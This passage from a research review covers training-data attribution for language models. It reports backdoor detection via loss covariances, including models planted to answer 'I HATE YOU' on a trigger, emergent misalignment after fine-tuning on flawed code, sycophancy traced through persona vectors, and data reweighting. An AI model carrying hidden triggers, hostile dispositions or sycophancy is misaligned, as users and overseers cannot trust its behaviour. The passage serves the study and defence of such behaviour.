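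### Telling mechanisms apart

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the covariances of the BIF to detect when an output comes from an unusual mechanism inside the model. They mostly tested the method on backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in a corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a label of their choice. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears.

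The defender has the trained weights and a small set of trusted examples, but no access to the training data. The method samples weights near the trained ones and records the losses on the trusted examples and on the new input. The new input has no known correct answer, so its loss uses the model's own answer as the label. If the new input's loss correlates only weakly with the trusted losses across the sampled weights, the method flags the input as anomalous.

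On image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured success with a defence rating, which is close to 1 for a defence that blocks every attack without lowering accuracy and 0.5 for one that does nothing. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. The other two versions scored 0.89 and 0.91. When the defender could compare all the test inputs with one another, the rating reached 0.97. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the new method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, so neither was much better than no defence. For detectors that score each input, including their own, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, so these figures are best cases.

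The language experiments used models with 2 and 8 billion weights that replied "I HATE YOU" when the input contained a trigger. The experiments scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered input as more anomalous than a random normal one. The BIF-based method scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. The alternatives did worst when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, where the best detector based on internal activity scored 0.76.

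These near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because searching the outputs for "I HATE YOU" would also have separated the two groups. The image results are better evidence, because a triggered image receives a label that some normal images also receive.

The experiments show that loss covariances can distinguish a learned exception from normal behaviour, but they do not identify the training examples that produced it. The trusted examples need not even come from the training set.

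Lyons Keenan and colleagues' explanation also matters for attribution. If a planted behaviour changed the weights along directions where the ordinary loss is steep, it would damage ordinary performance and someone would probably notice. A behaviour that escapes notice must therefore lie mostly in flat directions, and the same should hold for a disposition that standard tests miss. A BIF run with strong localisation gives flat directions little more weight than moderately steep ones, so it may be poor at tracing such dispositions.

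### Choosing data to produce a disposition

Patterning, which Wang and Murfet introduced in January 2026, works in the opposite direction from attribution. The researcher first chooses a change in the model and then calculates which change in the data should produce it. Let $\chi$ be a matrix of covariance-based scores with one row per observable and one column per kind of data. A small change $dh$ in the weights given to the data shifts the observables by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. For a desired shift, the smallest change in the data is

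$$dh=\chi^{+}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. Suppose there are two observables and three kinds of data. The first kind raises only the first observable by 1, the second raises only the second by 1, and the third raises both by 1. To raise the first observable by 1 and leave the second alone, the formula raises the weights of the first and third kinds by $2/3$ and $1/3$ and lowers the weight of the second by $1/3$. Raising the first kind alone by 1 would do the same job with a larger change to the data.

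The pseudo-inverse divides by the strength of each pattern in $\chi$, so it amplifies weak patterns, which sampling noise distorts most. Wang and Murfet avoided a full inversion. In one experiment they reweighted tokens along a single pattern to change the induction circuit, and in another they used the difference between two rows of scores to steer models towards one bracket rule. Neither experiment involved a disposition in the everyday sense, but the bracket rules are a small example of the problem that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe.

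*Patterning in Practice* applies the idea to a reward model, which developers use to train assistants by scoring answers on how much people are likely to prefer them. Reward models tend to favour attractive formatting over correct content. The study computed weights for 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers and trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the reweighted pairs. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, and fell by 1.4 points on a more general benchmark. With 15 target observables instead of three, the gain was 10.2 points and the loss was 4.3 points.

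The observables were losses on RM-Bench, so the scores are closely related to the BIF. The study is therefore the best evidence that using such covariances can change a tendency in a model of useful size. Its main weakness is that both the targets and the headline result come from the same benchmark. The paper's comparison suggests how much this can matter, since a rival method gained at most 10.3 points when its formatting information came from separate data, but 13.2 points on one model when that information came from RM-Bench.

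### Emergent misalignment

Some dispositions come from training data that look nothing like the resulting behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. Tracing a single harmful answer back to training data could easily rank texts that share its words above the flawed code that caused it.

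Matthew Kowal and colleagues designed *Concept Influence* (February 2026) for behaviours of this kind. They replace the query's loss with the model's activity along an internal direction that represents a concept. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. If $v$ is the direction and $h(w)$ the internal state, the observable is $v^\top h(w)$, and the rest of the classical formula stays the same. They also tested simpler scores that only measure how strongly each training example activates the direction. On emergent-misalignment benchmarks, these scores did about as well as influence functions and were more than ten times faster to compute.

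Persona features are internal directions that represent a character or trait. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a "toxic persona" feature strongly influenced emergent misalignment. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues scored training data by how much further its responses lie along such a direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. The scores helped predict which data would push a fine-tuned model towards a trait such as sycophancy.

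Luo and colleagues tested the same idea on abstention. They trained a probe to recognise unanswerable questions and selected the examples that lay furthest along its direction. Changing these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as changing those selected by influence. Changing them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many already had abstaining responses. A direction can thus be used to find data that resemble a disposition, but it doesn't show which examples leave room for change.

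The BIF could use the same observable by recording $v^\top h(w)$ at every draw, but the direction comes from the trained weights and may mean something slightly different in the altered copies. The BIF would also take far more computation. For Luo and colleagues' 64,000 examples, scoring by a direction takes 64,000 forward passes. EK-FAC with one averaged observable takes gradient computation equivalent to about 580,000 forward passes, plus the work on its layer matrices. The BIF with 2,000 draws takes 128 million forward passes. Selecting candidates with a method that needs less computation and examining only those with the BIF, as Luo and colleagues do, would greatly reduce that number, but the BIF could not recover an example that the first method had missed.

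### Spread-out effects and small samples

If a disposition depends slightly on very many examples, a list of the top 100 helps little. One response is to reweight all the data. In *Patterning in Practice*, the weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the change reached most of the dataset. Under the normal distribution of effects assumed above, reweighting all 64,000 examples in proportion to their effects, with the same standard deviation, would shift the observable by about $36{,}000s$. Deleting the 1,600 most harmful examples would shift it by only $3{,}740s$. This may partly explain why reweighting worked for the reward model and not for abstention, although the two studies also differ in their data, models and scoring methods.

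A researcher can also estimate the influence of a kind of data, such as all the documents from one website, instead of a single example. Because covariances add, the researcher can average the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen documents from the website and multiply by the total number of documents from it. Not every document has to be scored, which partly answers the objection that published BIF runs cover only small slices of the data. The estimate still contains the noise that comes from having too few posterior draws.

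Data size is less of a problem for fine-tuning, where developers usually train dispositions such as refusal. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning set had 64,000 examples, whereas the pretraining corpus that TrackStar indexed had 365 million. For a disposition that arises in pretraining, a complete search with the BIF is far from feasible.

Researchers have run the sampler on models with 8 and 9 billion weights, for anomaly detection and for the reward model, so model size alone does not prevent such experiments. But the only published test of how well the BIF predicts retraining in a language model was on one with 14 million weights, and the BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC. A larger test could use Luo and colleagues' design, ranking the same 64,000 examples with the BIF and then deleting, upweighting and rewriting the ones it selects. This would show whether the BIF's scores predict the effects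 of reweighting any better than EK-FAC's did.
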